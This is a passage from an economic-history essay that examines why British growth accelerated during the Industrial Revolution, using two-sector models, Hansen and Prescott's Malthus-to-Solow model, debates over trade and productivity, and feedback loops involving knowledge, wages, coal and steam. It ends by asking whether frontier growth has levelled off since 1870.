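where x is the modern sector's share. At the start, g is about 0.7 percent a year. The rest of the economy is then 19 times as large as the modern sector, which grows 4.5 percentage points faster and catches up after ln(19)/0.045 years, or about 65. With equal shares, total output grows by 2.75 percent a year. After about 114 years the modern share is 90 percent and total output grows by 4.55 percent.

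Growth then levels off towards 5 percent. The modern share and the growth rate both follow S-curves, so the growth rate steps up to a higher level, with the midpoint in year 65. For the first 65 years, though, the growth rate rises by more each year than the year before, as it would on a hyperbola. The economist Robin Hanson has fitted sums of exponentials like this one to the much longer history of world output.

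Britain was not a pure case, because cotton and iron did accelerate after 1760. The example also makes the modern sector far too dominant.

### Cheap cloth and expensive servants

The calculation values every year's output at first-year prices, as if cloth never got cheaper. *Productivity Growth During the First Industrial Revolution* (Harley and Crafts, 1998) reports that the volume of British cotton output was 125 times as large in 1841 as in 1770, but that the price of cotton goods relative to wages fell by a factor of 7.5. Measured in wages, the value of that output therefore rose about 17-fold.

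How much a sector's growth adds to total growth depends on the sector's share of spending. When a product gets cheaper, its share can rise or fall, depending on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which purchases of a good rise, relative to purchases of other goods, when its relative price falls by 1 percent. The share rises if the elasticity is above 1, because people buy enough more of the good to outweigh its lower price, and falls if the elasticity is below 1.

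If the 5 and 0.5 percent are the growth rates of output per worker in the two sectors, labour is the only input, and prices equal labour costs, then the modern product's relative price falls by 4.5 percent a year. With an elasticity of ε, the ratio of spending on the modern product to other spending changes by 4.5(ε − 1) percent a year. The table shows the resulting growth of output per worker in the whole economy, in percent a year.

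| Elasticity | At the start | After 65 years | After 114 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.75 | 4.55 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.5 |

An elasticity of 2 reproduces the original example exactly. The economy ends up growing at the rate of its fastest sector if products can easily replace each other, and at the rate of its slowest if people need both, even though innovation in the fast sector is just as rapid in both cases.

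The economist William Baumol described the second case, now known as Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s. A housemaid in 1850 could dust hardly more rooms than one in 1750, but her employer had to pay her enough to keep her from leaving for a mill. Services like hers become more expensive relative to manufactures, and if people still want them, these services take a growing share of spending.

In their model of the British economy, Harley and Crafts set the elasticity of substitution at 0.5 between manufactures, food and services, 2 between cotton and other textiles, and 5 between British and foreign cottons. They assumed these values rather than estimating them, but the values are plausible. Cotton producers could take customers from wool, linen and foreign spinners, but cotton could not take over the economy, because people cannot replace food with cloth. In Harley and Crafts's accounts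 for 1841, after about seventy years of mechanisation, sales of cotton goods equal about 10 percent of national income, farm output 22 percent and services 42 percent.

### Malthus to Solow

Hansen and Prescott (2002), in *Malthus to Solow*, go to the opposite extreme and let the old and new sectors make the same good. Buyers don't care which sector it came from, so nothing holds back the switch to the better technology. They name the two technologies after Thomas Malthus and the growth theorist Robert Solow. The Malthus technology needs land and can be thought of as family farms, while the Solow technology needs only labour and capital, like a factory. With the values Hansen and Prescott chose in a 1998 draft, the two are

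farm output = A K^0.1 N^0.6 L^0.3

factory output = B K^0.4 N^0.6

where K is capital, N is labour and L is land, whose total supply is fixed. A and B are the TFP of each technology. Both grow at constant rates for ever, A by about 0.09 percent a year and B by about 1.2 percent.

At first B is so low that no factory could make a profit. Better farming raises income, but the population then grows, leaving each worker with less land, until income per person is back where it started. Population growth equals the growth rate of farm productivity divided by land's exponent, 0.09/0.3, or 0.3 percent a year, which is about what Hansen and Prescott find for England before 1800. Wages and the return on capital stay constant.

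A factory opens once it can produce a unit of output for less than the unit is worth. If w is the wage and r is the rental price of capital, that requires

B > (r/0.4)^0.4 × (w/0.6)^0.6

The right-hand side is what the labour and capital for one unit would cost if B were 1. It stays constant as long as everyone farms, because w and r stay constant. B keeps growing, so it must eventually exceed the right-hand side. Hansen and Prescott therefore call the transition inevitable. It requires no change in tastes, policy or the pace of invention.

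Factories then draw workers and capital away from farms. Because factories don't need land, population growth no longer pushes income back down, and wages begin to rise. Some farming always continues because land has no other use, but in the simulation it employs less than 1 percent of labour and capital after three generations of 35 years. Growth of output per person rises from zero towards B's growth rate divided by 0.6, which is 2 percent a year. It exceeds B's own growth because richer workers save more, which adds to the capital stock. Total output grows faster than 2 percent a year for a time because the population is growing too, at a rate that peaks at about 2 percent a year before falling to zero.

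The model produces a step up in the growth rate from two technologies that each improve at a constant pace. It does not explain why growth settled at 2 percent, because Hansen and Prescott chose the growth rate of factory productivity, 1.2 percent a year, to match growth after the Second World War. A problem with this choice is that it implies factory productivity rose almost 400-fold between 1300 and 1800, when no factories were operating.

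Farming also declines too quickly in the model. British farming still employed 24 percent of the labour force in 1841. By Hansen and Prescott's own figures, American farmland was worth 88 percent of a year's GDP in 1870 and 37 percent in 1929. The model has only one good, so it leaves out the demand for food that kept people on the land.

Land rents do support its account of the escape from land. Population, wages and capital all grew quickly after 1750, which should have made land much more expensive, but rents stayed almost flat in the data of Bouscasse and colleagues. *Explosive growth from substitution*, a forum post about those data, even argues that substitution away from land would have been enough to cause the take-off without any other growth in productivity.

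The transition looks less inevitable if inventors choose what to improve. *Directed Technical Change and the British Industrial Revolution* (Pezzey, Stern and Lu, 2017) models one sector that uses a fixed supply of wood and another that uses coal at a fixed price. When the two sectors' products are easy to substitute for each other, an industrial revolution may never happen, because inventors can keep improving the wood-using sector while growth stays slow. Scarcer wood or faster population growth makes the switch to coal more likely. In Hansen and Prescott's model, by contrast, easy substitution speeds up the transition, because factory technology improves whether or not anyone uses it.

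### Were the other industries standing still?

How much of Britain's acceleration came from changing shares depends partly on how narrow the modern sector was. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey estimated productivity gains in the best-documented industries, weighted each by the industry's sales relative to national output, and assigned whatever was left of national productivity growth to everything else. Crafts and Harley later repeated the exercise. Temin (1997), in *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, set the three versions side by side, in percentage points a year for 1780–1860:

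| Source of productivity growth | McCloskey | Crafts | Harley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Woollens and worsteds | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Iron | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Canals, railways and shipping | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Agriculture | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Everything else | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.19 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

Crafts kept McCloskey's figure for every named industry but used his own lower estimate for the total, so the whole reduction fell on "everything else", which shrank from 0.55 to 0.07 percentage points. The apparent stagnation of hatters, brewers and button-makers therefore came from subtracting the named industries from the total, and nobody had measured it directly. If the true total were 0.3 points higher than Crafts thought, the contribution of "everything else" would be 0.37 points.

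Temin looked for evidence in foreign trade instead, using David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage extended to many goods. The essay *The Book of T* goes through his model in detail. Suppose a good takes a hours of labour to make in Britain and a* hours abroad, and that hourly wages are w and w*. Britain can make the good more cheaply if

a*/a > w/w*

that is, if its productivity advantage in that good is larger than its wage disadvantage. Say British wages are 1.2 times foreign wages and British button-makers are 1.3 times as productive as foreign ones. Britain exports buttons. Now cotton mills become more productive and bid British wages up to 1.5 times the foreign level. If button-making has not improved, buttons are now cheaper abroad and Britain should import them. Progress in a few industries should therefore have narrowed the range of British exports, while widespread progress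 should have broadened it.

Around 1850, when the gap between cotton and the lagging industries should have been at its widest, Britain still exported a broad range of other manufactures. These included linen worth £4.7 million a year and more than £5 million of cutlery, brassware and other metal goods, along with parasols, hats and painters' colours. Apart from silks, clocks and watches and a few cotton and woollen articles, it imported almost nothing but food and raw materials. Temin concluded that the other industries could not all have been backward. Goods other than cotton, woollens and iron fell from 44 percent of manufactured exports in the mid-1790s to 28 percent in the mid-1830s, then rose to 36 percent in the mid-1850s. However, Temin tested only whether Britain exported such goods at all.

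Temin's model leaves out land, and Harley and Crafts (2000) based their reply, *Simulating the Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, on that omission. They argued that a growing population with limited farmland had to export more to pay for imported food. Cotton exports could not pay for all of it, because foreigners would buy more cotton only at much lower prices. Exports of other goods could pay for the rest, even without technical progress, because British goods differed slightly from foreign ones. Some buyers would still choose a British hat, for example, at a slightly higher price.

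In their 1998 working paper, Harley and Crafts simulate the economy with no productivity growth in a group of industries they call "other traded manufactures". Exports from these industries still grow 2.3-fold between 1770 and 1841, close to the historical figure of 2.1. Without diminishing returns in farming, they grow only 1.2-fold. The simulation is less accurate elsewhere. Metal exports rise 31-fold, compared with 4.5-fold in the historical estimates, and imports of temperate farm products rise 15-fold instead of about 7-fold. Output of the other traded manufactures rises 2.8-fold in the simulation but fourfold in the historical estimates, so productivity in those industries may have grown somewhat.

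Later work supports the emphasis on food and population. In *The growing dependence of Britain on trade during the Industrial Revolution*, Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor find that trade made little difference to British living standards in the 1760s but a very large difference in the 1850s. They attribute this change mainly to population growth and uneven technical change.

A long list of exports is thus compatible with either view. It shows that Britain's other industries were advanced enough to sell abroad, but not how fast they were improving. In the productivity accounts, the two views differ by about half a percentage point of growth a year. If Temin is right, much of that half point came from progress across many ordinary trades, and the rising share of a few fast-growing industries explains less of the acceleration.

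## How inventions, wages and coal reinforced one another

A fast-growing modern sector can raise national growth for decades, but only if its industries keep improving. Many earlier inventions had brought one large gain and then little more, and cotton machinery could have done the same. Economic historians have proposed several feedback loops to explain why it didn't. Joel Mokyr argues that science and technology improve each other. Robert Allen argues that high wages make machines worth buying, and that the machines then raise wages. Other historians emphasise coal, which fuelled the engines that helped miners dig more of it.

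Whether a loop makes growth accelerate depends on how strong it is. Suppose a new machine raises productivity by 1 percent, and that this leads, one trip around the loop later, to a further rise of k percent. The trip after that adds k² percent, and so on. If k is below 1, the additions shrink, and they sum to

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

If each trip around the loop adds half as much as the last (k = 0.5), a 1 percent improvement grows to 2 percent in total and then stops growing. If each trip adds as much as the last (k = 1), growth is exponential. The growth rate keeps rising only if k stays above 1.

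A loop with k below 1 can still permanently raise the growth rate if improvements also keep arriving from outside it. If these add 0.5 percent per trip around the loop and k is 0.5, growth climbs towards 1 percent per trip and levels off. The value of k is the product of the strengths of the links in the loop. If 1 percent more technology leads to 0.5 percent more science, and 1 percent more science leads to 0.8 percent more technology, k is 0.4.

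### Knowing how and knowing why

Mokyr shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for his work on how technological progress came to sustain growth. His *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology* describes a technique as a set of instructions, like a recipe. He calls knowledge of such instructions prescriptive and knowledge of how nature behaves propositional. A technique's epistemic base is the propositional knowledge behind it, which is sometimes only the fact that the technique works. In 1795, for example, the Frenchman Nicolas Appert found that food kept if he cooked it and sealed it from the air. By 1814 Bryan Donkin was supplying the Royal Navy with canned soup and meat, though neither man knew that the heat killed microbes.

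People can use a technique without understanding why it works, but they will find it hard to improve because they have to try changes more or less at random. A wider epistemic base, meaning more knowledge of why techniques work, helps inventors judge which changes are promising. Nineteenth-century chemists, for example, knew enough to avoid alchemy, which Isaac Newton had worked on. Mokyr compares a fixed epistemic base to a fixed factor of production, such as land in farming. While the base stays the same, each improvement tends to be smaller than the last, and there may be a limit to how far a technique can improve.

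New technology can also widen the base of knowledge behind it, making further inventions possible. Mokyr's Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), gives the steam engine as an example. Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643, Otto von Guericke built a vacuum pump, and experiments with vacuums led to Denis Papin's model steam engine of 1707. Similarly, in 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister built a microscope lens that removed the blur and false colours of earlier ones, allowing biologists to see cells and bacteria clearly.

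### Why earlier bursts of growth faded

Economies had grown before 1760. Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, uses the word "efflorescence" for a spurt in which population and living standards rise together, towns grow and technology improves. His examples include medieval Europe, the Dutch Republic in its Golden Age and China under the Qing dynasty. None led to continuous growth. Mokyr (2005), in *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, writes that the economic success of Venice and the Dutch Republic had disappeared by 1800.

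Mokyr thinks growth before 1750 came mainly from wider trade and better institutions, both of which run into diminishing returns. When two regions first trade, both gain a lot. Each further cut in transport costs brings a smaller gain, and once trade costs nothing, no further gain is possible. Similarly, a country that already has good courts and property rights gains little by perfecting them. Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable?* (2026) reprints a passage of the lecture in which Mokyr calls this the "curse of concavity" and applies it to capital accumulation too.

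Medieval Europe also produced or adopted many important inventions, including the mechanical clock, spectacles, movable type and the windmill. But Mokyr calls it "a world of engineering without mechanics, iron-making without metallurgy". Most people worked in farming, where progress was very slow, and craftsmen who improved one tool seldom learned anything that helped them improve the next, so k in the formula was close to zero.

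Goldstone gives technology a larger part in these earlier spurts than Mokyr does. If he is right, Mokyr's explanation would also have to account for why invention repeatedly stalled after promising starts. In *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?*, Goldstone (2015) says that historians need to explain a lasting acceleration of income per person, based on innovation in many areas, from energy and materials to transport and government. More cotton and iron would not have been enough. Mokyr notes that nobody in 1815 could have known whether the progress of British manufacturing would last, and some political economists expected it to stop.

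### How strong the knowledge loop was

Science contributed little directly to the first machines. Econlib's biography of Mokyr cites the spinning jenny, built in the 1760s by the tinkerer James Hargreaves, as an invention that needed no scientific principles. Mokyr accepts that most advances in physics and chemistry came too late to affect late eighteenth-century industry. But he argues that without wider knowledge the process would have "fizzled out" later, so his theory better explains why growth continued in the nineteenth century than why it began in the eighteenth.

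Mokyr also defines useful knowledge more broadly than science. It includes tables of the right temperature for a vessel, the right fertiliser for a soil or the best viscosity for a lubricant, which people compiled long before anyone could explain them. This makes the theory more plausible for the eighteenth century but harder to test, because knowledge of this kind has no natural unit and nobody has estimated how much an extra 1 percent of it added to productivity. Mokyr admits that it is provocative to say people before 1750 knew "relatively little" without a way to measure what they knew.

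Several things limited the loop. Before cheap printing and reliable post, knowledge was often expensive to obtain. Written instructions are also incomplete, as Mokyr points out in *Bottom-up or top-down?*, so a new design needed craftsmen who knew how to fill the gaps. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a popular account of the award, attributes Britain's lead partly to its many skilled artisans and engineers, and partly to a Parliament in which established interests found it harder than before to block new methods.

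In his lecture slides, Mokyr describes science and technology as a positive feedback loop that "possibly diverges", though nothing in the theory requires it to. He notes that learning more about the principles behind any single technique eventually brings smaller and smaller gains, so continued progress depends on science opening up new fields. He is optimistic about this because better instruments let researchers make discoveries that were once out of reach. His argument supports continued invention rather than divergence, and continued invention would require a k of 1 or less and a steady supply of new ideas.

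Mokyr suggests that such a supply could have come from the Enlightenment. He argues that its belief that people could improve their lives by understanding nature encouraged both scientists and inventors. If so, part of the progress in both science and invention came from outside the loop, and a fairly weak loop could have sustained that progress. The Nobel account describes the resulting growth as "remarkably stable".

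### Expensive workers and cheap fuel

Allen begins with prices. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), he argues that eighteenth-century Britain had an unusual combination of high wages and cheap coal, which made it profitable to replace workers with machines and fuel. Suppose a machine costs K, saves h days of labour a year and burns c tons of coal. Let w be the daily wage, p the price of a ton of coal, and r the annual cost of interest and wear as a fraction of the machine's price. The machine is worth buying if

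wh − pc > rK

A hypothetical machine costs 100 shillings, saves 60 days of labour a year and burns one ton of coal a year. With r at 20 percent, its capital cost is 20 shillings a year. Where labour costs 1 shilling a day and coal costs 10 shillings a ton, the machine saves 50 shillings a year after the cost of coal. Where labour costs half as much and coal twice as much, it saves only 10 shillings, so employers have no reason to buy it and inventors have little reason to spend years developing it.

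Allen's best-known case is the spinning jenny. It burned no coal, so whether it was worth buying depended only on wages and the price of the machine. By his figures, a jenny cost about 134 days of a spinner's wages in England and 311 in France. He estimated the annual return at about 38 percent in England and 2.5 percent in France. As machines raised output per worker, employers could afford to pay more, and higher wages made the next machine worth buying.

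### The dispute over wages

The theory depends on English labour having been expensive, and much of the evidence came from the daily rates of building workers. In 2018 Judy Stephenson showed that London building accounts often recorded what contractors charged their clients, and estimated that the workers received 20 to 30 percent less. Allen replied in 2019, defending the view that English wages were high by international standards. A correction of this size would weaken his case but not overturn it. If English spinners also earned a quarter less than he assumed, the price of a jenny in England would rise from 134 to 179 days' wages, still far below the French figure.

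Builders' wages are a poor guide to how much a spinning machine saved in wages, because most hand spinners were women and children. In 2019 Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider collected evidence on spinners' pay and concluded that it was too low to explain the invention of the spinning jenny. Allen disputed this in 2020. In *The Wages of Women in England, 1260–1850*, Humphries and Weisdorf find that women who could not work long hours lost ground to men and to women who worked full-time during the Industrial Revolution, and fell increasingly "adrift" from any high-wage economy.

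Low earnings alone don't show that spinners' labour was cheap, however, because a manufacturer cares about the labour cost of a pound of yarn. A poorly paid spinner who works slowly may cost at least as much per pound as a well-paid one who works fast. The same reasoning can also count against Allen. Morgan Kelly, Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda argued in 2014 that English workers earned more because they were better fed and more skilled, and so produced more in a day. If so, high wages would not have made English labour expensive relative to its output.

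Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf later examined men's incomes in *Unreal wages?*, using payments to men hired by the year, which show annual income directly. Historians usually estimate annual income by multiplying a worker's daily wage by an assumed number of working days. Humphries and Weisdorf found that this method overstates incomes in the Middle Ages and understates them during the Industrial Revolution. An earlier version of the paper attributes the errors to the assumed length of the working year. People had come to work more days, which historians call the "industrious revolution". This evidence makes English workers look richer in the eighteenth century, but it doesn't show that a day of their labour had become more expensive.

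### From machines back to wages

Allen's loop could keep going only if machines raised wages, and his own work suggests that for a long time they hardly did. In a 2009 article on what he called "Engels' pause", he estimated that output per worker rose by about 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 and real wages by about 12 percent. On these figures, wages rose by only about 0.26 percent for each 1 percent rise in productivity. Even if every 1 percent rise in wages had led employers to adopt machines that raised productivity by 1 percent, k would have been about 0.26, and an initial 10 percent rise in wages would have grown to only about 13.5 percent.

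That calculation is rough because other things also affected wages in those years, including fast population growth and the wars with France. Much of the remaining gain went to profits, which owners could spend on more machines, but capital accumulation also has diminishing returns. After about 1840 wages kept up with productivity much better, so the loop must have become stronger. But for growth to accelerate without limit, each 1 percent rise in wages would have had to raise productivity by more than 1 percent, and there is no sign in the wage evidence of a response that large.

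High wages also can't produce the inventions themselves. They create demand for labour-saving machines, but someone still has to work out how to build them. Allen's loop is therefore better at explaining why Britain adopted the first machines before its neighbours than why better ones kept appearing, which requires something like Mokyr's loop.

### The limit that coal removed

In an economy without coal, nearly all heat and muscle power comes from plants. The historian E. A. Wrigley called this an organic economy. Its energy supply depends on how much grows each year. Woods, pasture and crops compete for the same land, so making more charcoal for ironmaking leaves less land for food. Coal is the remains of plants that grew over millions of years, and miners could dig it from under a field that still produced a harvest.

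Wrigley estimated in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010) that producing as much heat from wood as the country got from coal would have required woodland covering about 35 percent of the country in 1800 and about 150 percent in 1850. His own explanation for why efflorescences ended is that even the most advanced organic economies eventually ran short of land. The Dutch had peat as well, but much less of it than Britain had coal.

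Some economic historians think this overstates the importance of coal. Gregory Clark and David Jacks argued in 2007 that England could have imported timber from the Baltic at a modest cost. That may be true for the eighteenth century, but it is much harder to believe for 1850, when replacing coal would have taken more woodland than the country's whole area and foreign suppliers would surely have raised their prices. Removing a limit allows growth to continue but doesn't determine its rate, since a country with unlimited coal and no new ideas for using it would only burn more.

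### Engines that helped to mine their own fuel

Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Miners could then dig deeper and produce more coal. Coal, in the form of coke, made iron cheaper, and cheap iron went into engines, boilers and rails. Railways then carried coal to places where it had been too expensive. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) measures how much steam added to growth.

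The loop was slow at first because the engines were wasteful. Newcomen's design burned about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, so it made sense mainly at coal mines, where fuel was very cheap. James Watt's engine, patented in 1769, cut this to 12.5 pounds, but water power remained cheaper for many purposes. Steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830, when each provided about 160,000 horsepower. Steam engines then made up about 1.5 percent of Britain's capital stock.

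The next large fuel saving came from high-pressure steam. Arthur Woolf pioneered it early in the nineteenth century in Cornwall, where tin mines needed pumping and coal was expensive. Textile mills could not use it profitably until the Lancashire boiler appeared in the early 1840s. After 1850, advances in the theory of heat explained why high pressure saved fuel, and engineers pursued it much harder. Fuel use fell to about 5 pounds per horsepower-hour in the middle of the century and 2 pounds early in the twentieth. This is the clearest case of Mokyr's loop, since engineers built the engines first and the theory then helped them build better ones.

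Crafts divides the contribution of steam engines to growth in output per worker into two parts. The first comes from giving each worker more steam power. Between 1850 and 1870, horsepower per worker grew by 5.2 percent a year and income from engines was about 1.2 percent of national income, so this part was 5.2 times 0.012, or about 0.06 percentage points a year. The second comes from cheaper power. The fall in the cost of steam power over those twenty years saved about 1.2 percent of GDP, which is another 0.06 points a year. He treats railways in a similar way. The table gives the results in percentage points of annual growth in output per worker.

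| Period | Growth of steam horsepower per worker, percent a year | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 4.3 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 3.9 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 4.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 5.2 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 3.9 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam added almost nothing to growth during the classic Industrial Revolution and had its greatest effect about eighty years or more after Watt's patent. Growth accounts that Crafts reproduces imply that output per worker grew by about 0.4 percent a year in 1780–1831 and 1.15 percent in 1831–1873. Steam's contribution rose by nearly 0.3 percentage points between the two periods, about a third of the acceleration. Even at its peak, steam added little more than half as much to annual productivity growth as information technology did in the United States between 1974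 and 1990 (0.68 points).

The estimates leave out benefits that other industries got from steam without paying for them. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850, because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. The benefits may have been larger later, when engines such as the Corliss, which reached Britain in 1861, gave factories a smoother supply of power. Including them would make steam's estimated effect larger and later still. The estimates also cover only steam, although much of Britain's coal heated homes and furnaces. Crafts warns that they do not show how much slower growth would have been without steam, because investors would have put their money into something else.

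The growth of steam power did not keep speeding up, as it should have if the coal loop had been strong enough to make growth rise without limit. Horsepower per worker grew by about 4 or 5 percent a year throughout, with a modest peak in 1850–1870. Engines added more to national growth mainly because their share of national income rose from 0.1 to 2.2 percent, as a fast-growing sector's share does in the simple two-sector calculation. Railway capital per worker grew by 22.8 percent a year in 1830–1850, 5.9 percent in 1850–1870 and 0.4 percent after that. Once lines connected the main towns, there was less to gain from building more.

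Engines were also approaching physical limits. A pound of good coal contains enough energy for about five horsepower-hours, so even a perfect engine would burn about 0.2 pounds per horsepower-hour. By the early twentieth century, engineers had improved on Newcomen's engine fifteenfold, leaving room for at most another tenfold improvement. Allen points out that the fuel savings also ended Britain's advantage. An engine that burned 30 pounds per horsepower-hour needed nearly free coal, but one that burned 2 pounds was worth buying even where coal was expensive and wages were low.

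## Whether growth levelled off after 1870

No feedback loop that historians have measured in Britain was strong enough to make growth rise without limit. If the loops were equally weak elsewhere, growth rates should have settled at some point after 1870. Output per person in the United States, which took over from Britain as the frontier economy, has grown by about 2 percent a year for most of the time since then. But productivity growth in Western Europe was fastest in the decades after the Second World War and has slowed ever since, and growth of total world output also peaked between 1950 and 1973.

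### Steady American incomes, unsteady productivity

*The Past, Present and Future of European Productivity* (Bergeaud, 2024) compares the United States with the euro area, whose historical figures it reconstructs from the records of eleven member countries. The table gives annual growth in percent. Growth in output per person is calculated from Bergeaud's figures as total output growth minus population growth. Growth in output per hour is TFP growth plus the contribution of extra capital per hour worked.

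| | 1890–1913 | 1913–50 | 1950–75 | 1975–95 | 1995–2005 | 2005–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, output per person | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| US, output per hour | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| US, TFP | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Euro area, output per person | 1.3 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Euro area, output per hour | 1.7 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
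| Euro area, TFP | 1.2 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

American output per person grew at nearly the same rate, about 2 percent a year, in five successive periods covering 115 years, two world wars and the Great Depression. Growth in output per hour varied more, doubling after 1913 and then falling by more than half by 1975–95. Changes in how much Americans worked offset these swings. Between 1913 and 1950 the average worker's hours fell by 1 percent a year, so Americans took part of the productivity gain as leisure. Between 1975 and 1995 productivity grew slowly, but the share of the population in work rose by 0.7 percent a year, largely because more women took paid jobs. The steady growth in output per person is therefore partly a coincidence, and it is weak evidence that technology advanced at a steady pace.

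The last period, which includes the financial crisis of 2008 and the pandemic, is the exception. If output per person had kept growing by 2 percent a year after 2005, it would have been about 20 percent higher in 2022 than it was. Growth has been better since. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, American output per hour rose by 2.2 percent in 2024. BNP Paribas' *Charts of the Week* (2026) attributes the recent improvement more to past investment and to changes after the pandemic, such as remote working, than to artificial intelligence. Even if productivity keeps growing by 2.2 percent a year, it would only be growing as fast as it did in 1995–2005.

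### Western Europe's delayed surge

Productivity in the euro area quadrupled between 1950 and 1980, but much of this growth reversed an earlier decline relative to the United States. Between 1913 and 1950, output per hour grew by 1.2 percent a year in the euro area and 3.0 percent in the United States, so the euro area's productivity roughly halved relative to America's. From 1950 to 1975 the rates were 5.0 and 2.3 percent, which returned the euro area almost exactly to its relative position in 1913. Over the whole period from 1913 to 1975, productivity grew by an average of 2.7 percent a year in both economies.

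Catching up also explains why such growth could not last, since a country that has adopted the leader's methods has nothing left to copy. In 1995 an hour of work produced goods and services worth $47.1 in the euro area and $46.6 in the United States, at 2015 prices. Catching up alone does not explain why Europe then fell behind. Its productivity growth fell to about half the American rate over the next ten years, and Bergeaud puts the gap in output per hour at 18 percent by 2019.

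This series has therefore not levelled off at a higher rate. Growth in output per hour was 0.7 percent a year in 2005–22, less than half its rate before the First World War. A BNP Paribas research note cites an estimate from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, that output per hour in the EU rose by 1.4 percent in 2025, the fastest growth in a decade.

### Population, catch-up and world output

In a textbook chapter on long-run growth, the economic historian Bradford DeLong estimates that world population grew by less than 0.1 percent a year on average between 5000 BC and 1800. Income per person hardly rose, so total output grew very slowly as well. Most figures for the world economy since then come from Angus Maddison, who spent decades assembling national accounts for past centuries. The estimates he published in 2003 imply these annual growth rates, in percent (parts may not sum because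 of rounding):

| Period | World output | World population | World output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–70 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 1913–50 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1950–73 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 1973–2001 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

World output has grown at a roughly steady 3 percent a year since 1973. An observer in that year could reasonably have thought that growth was still accelerating, because the growth rate had more than doubled from each period to the next, apart from the years of war and depression. Faster population growth accounted for about a third of the rise in the growth rate after 1950, and slower population growth for about a sixth of the fall after 1973. Changes in the growth of output per person accounted for the rest.

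World output per person can accelerate and slow down even if growth at the frontier never changes. Suppose two regions have equal populations and output per person grows by 2 percent a year in both, but one region produces four times as much per person as the other. The poorer region then starts to copy the richer one and closes the gap over 50 years, which requires growth of 4.8 percent a year. Their combined growth in output per person first rises from 2 to 2.6 percent, then climbs to 3.4 percent as the poorer region's share of output increases. When the gap closes, combined growth drops back to 2 percent.

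In *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare*, Baumol found from Maddison's figures that productivity levels in industrial countries drew much closer together between 1870 and 1979. As Romer (1994) recounts, countries such as Japan and Italy closed much of the gap with the United States. DeLong objected in 1988 that Maddison's countries had all become rich by the end of the period, so some convergence was bound to appear. Baumol found no such convergence among less developed countries. China and India began to grow fast later, which helps explain why world output growth has stayed well above its pre-1950 rate.

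The choice of series therefore strongly affects forecasts. A report on the prospects for very fast growth by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, contrasts the steady 2 percent growth at the frontier with the growth rate of world output. The world rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, and then only a few hundred to reach 3 percent. But most of the final rise to its peak came from population growth and from countries adopting methods that already existed elsewhere.

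### Three tests for a lasting acceleration

The economist Paul Romer tried to remove the effect of copying by following whichever country had the highest productivity at the time. Romer (1986), in *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth*, took output per hour from Maddison and found these annual growth rates:

| Leading country | Period | Growth of output per hour, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1700–1785 | −0.07 |
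| United Kingdom | 1785–1820 | 0.5 |
| United Kingdom | 1820–1890 | 1.4 |
| United States | 1890–1979 | 2.3 |

Growth at the frontier seemed to have risen for almost three centuries. American output per person also seemed to be accelerating. It grew by 0.58 percent a year in 1800–40, 1.44 percent in 1840–80, 1.78 percent in 1880–1920, 1.68 percent in 1920–60 and 2.47 percent in 1960–78.

Neither trend has continued since. On Bergeaud's figures, American output per hour grew by about 1.3 percent a year between 1975 and 2022, no faster than Britain's in 1820–90. Extending the last row of the table to 2022 would hide the slowdown, because average growth for 1890–2022 is still 2.1 percent. Across the shorter periods in Bergeaud's table, growth in output per hour was highest in 1913–50. Output per person grew by about 1.6 percent a year in 1975–2022, well below the 2.47 percent at the end of Romer's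 series.

In Romer's model, growth can rise towards a maximum rate but never exceed it, so it steps up to a higher rate rather than rising without limit. Knowledge becomes more useful the more of it there is, which speeds up growth, but extra spending on research brings diminishing returns. These diminishing returns limit how fast knowledge can grow, and therefore how fast output per person can grow.

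If an economist in 1929 had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of American output per person since 1880 and extended it to 1987, the forecast would have been only about 5 percent too high (Jones 1995, *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*). Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year before 1929 and 1.75 percent after. Meanwhile the number of scientists and engineers doing research had grown rapidly, which should have raised the growth rate permanently according to several leading theories when Jones wrote. Jones (2002) still called American growth "surprisingly stable" over 125 years.

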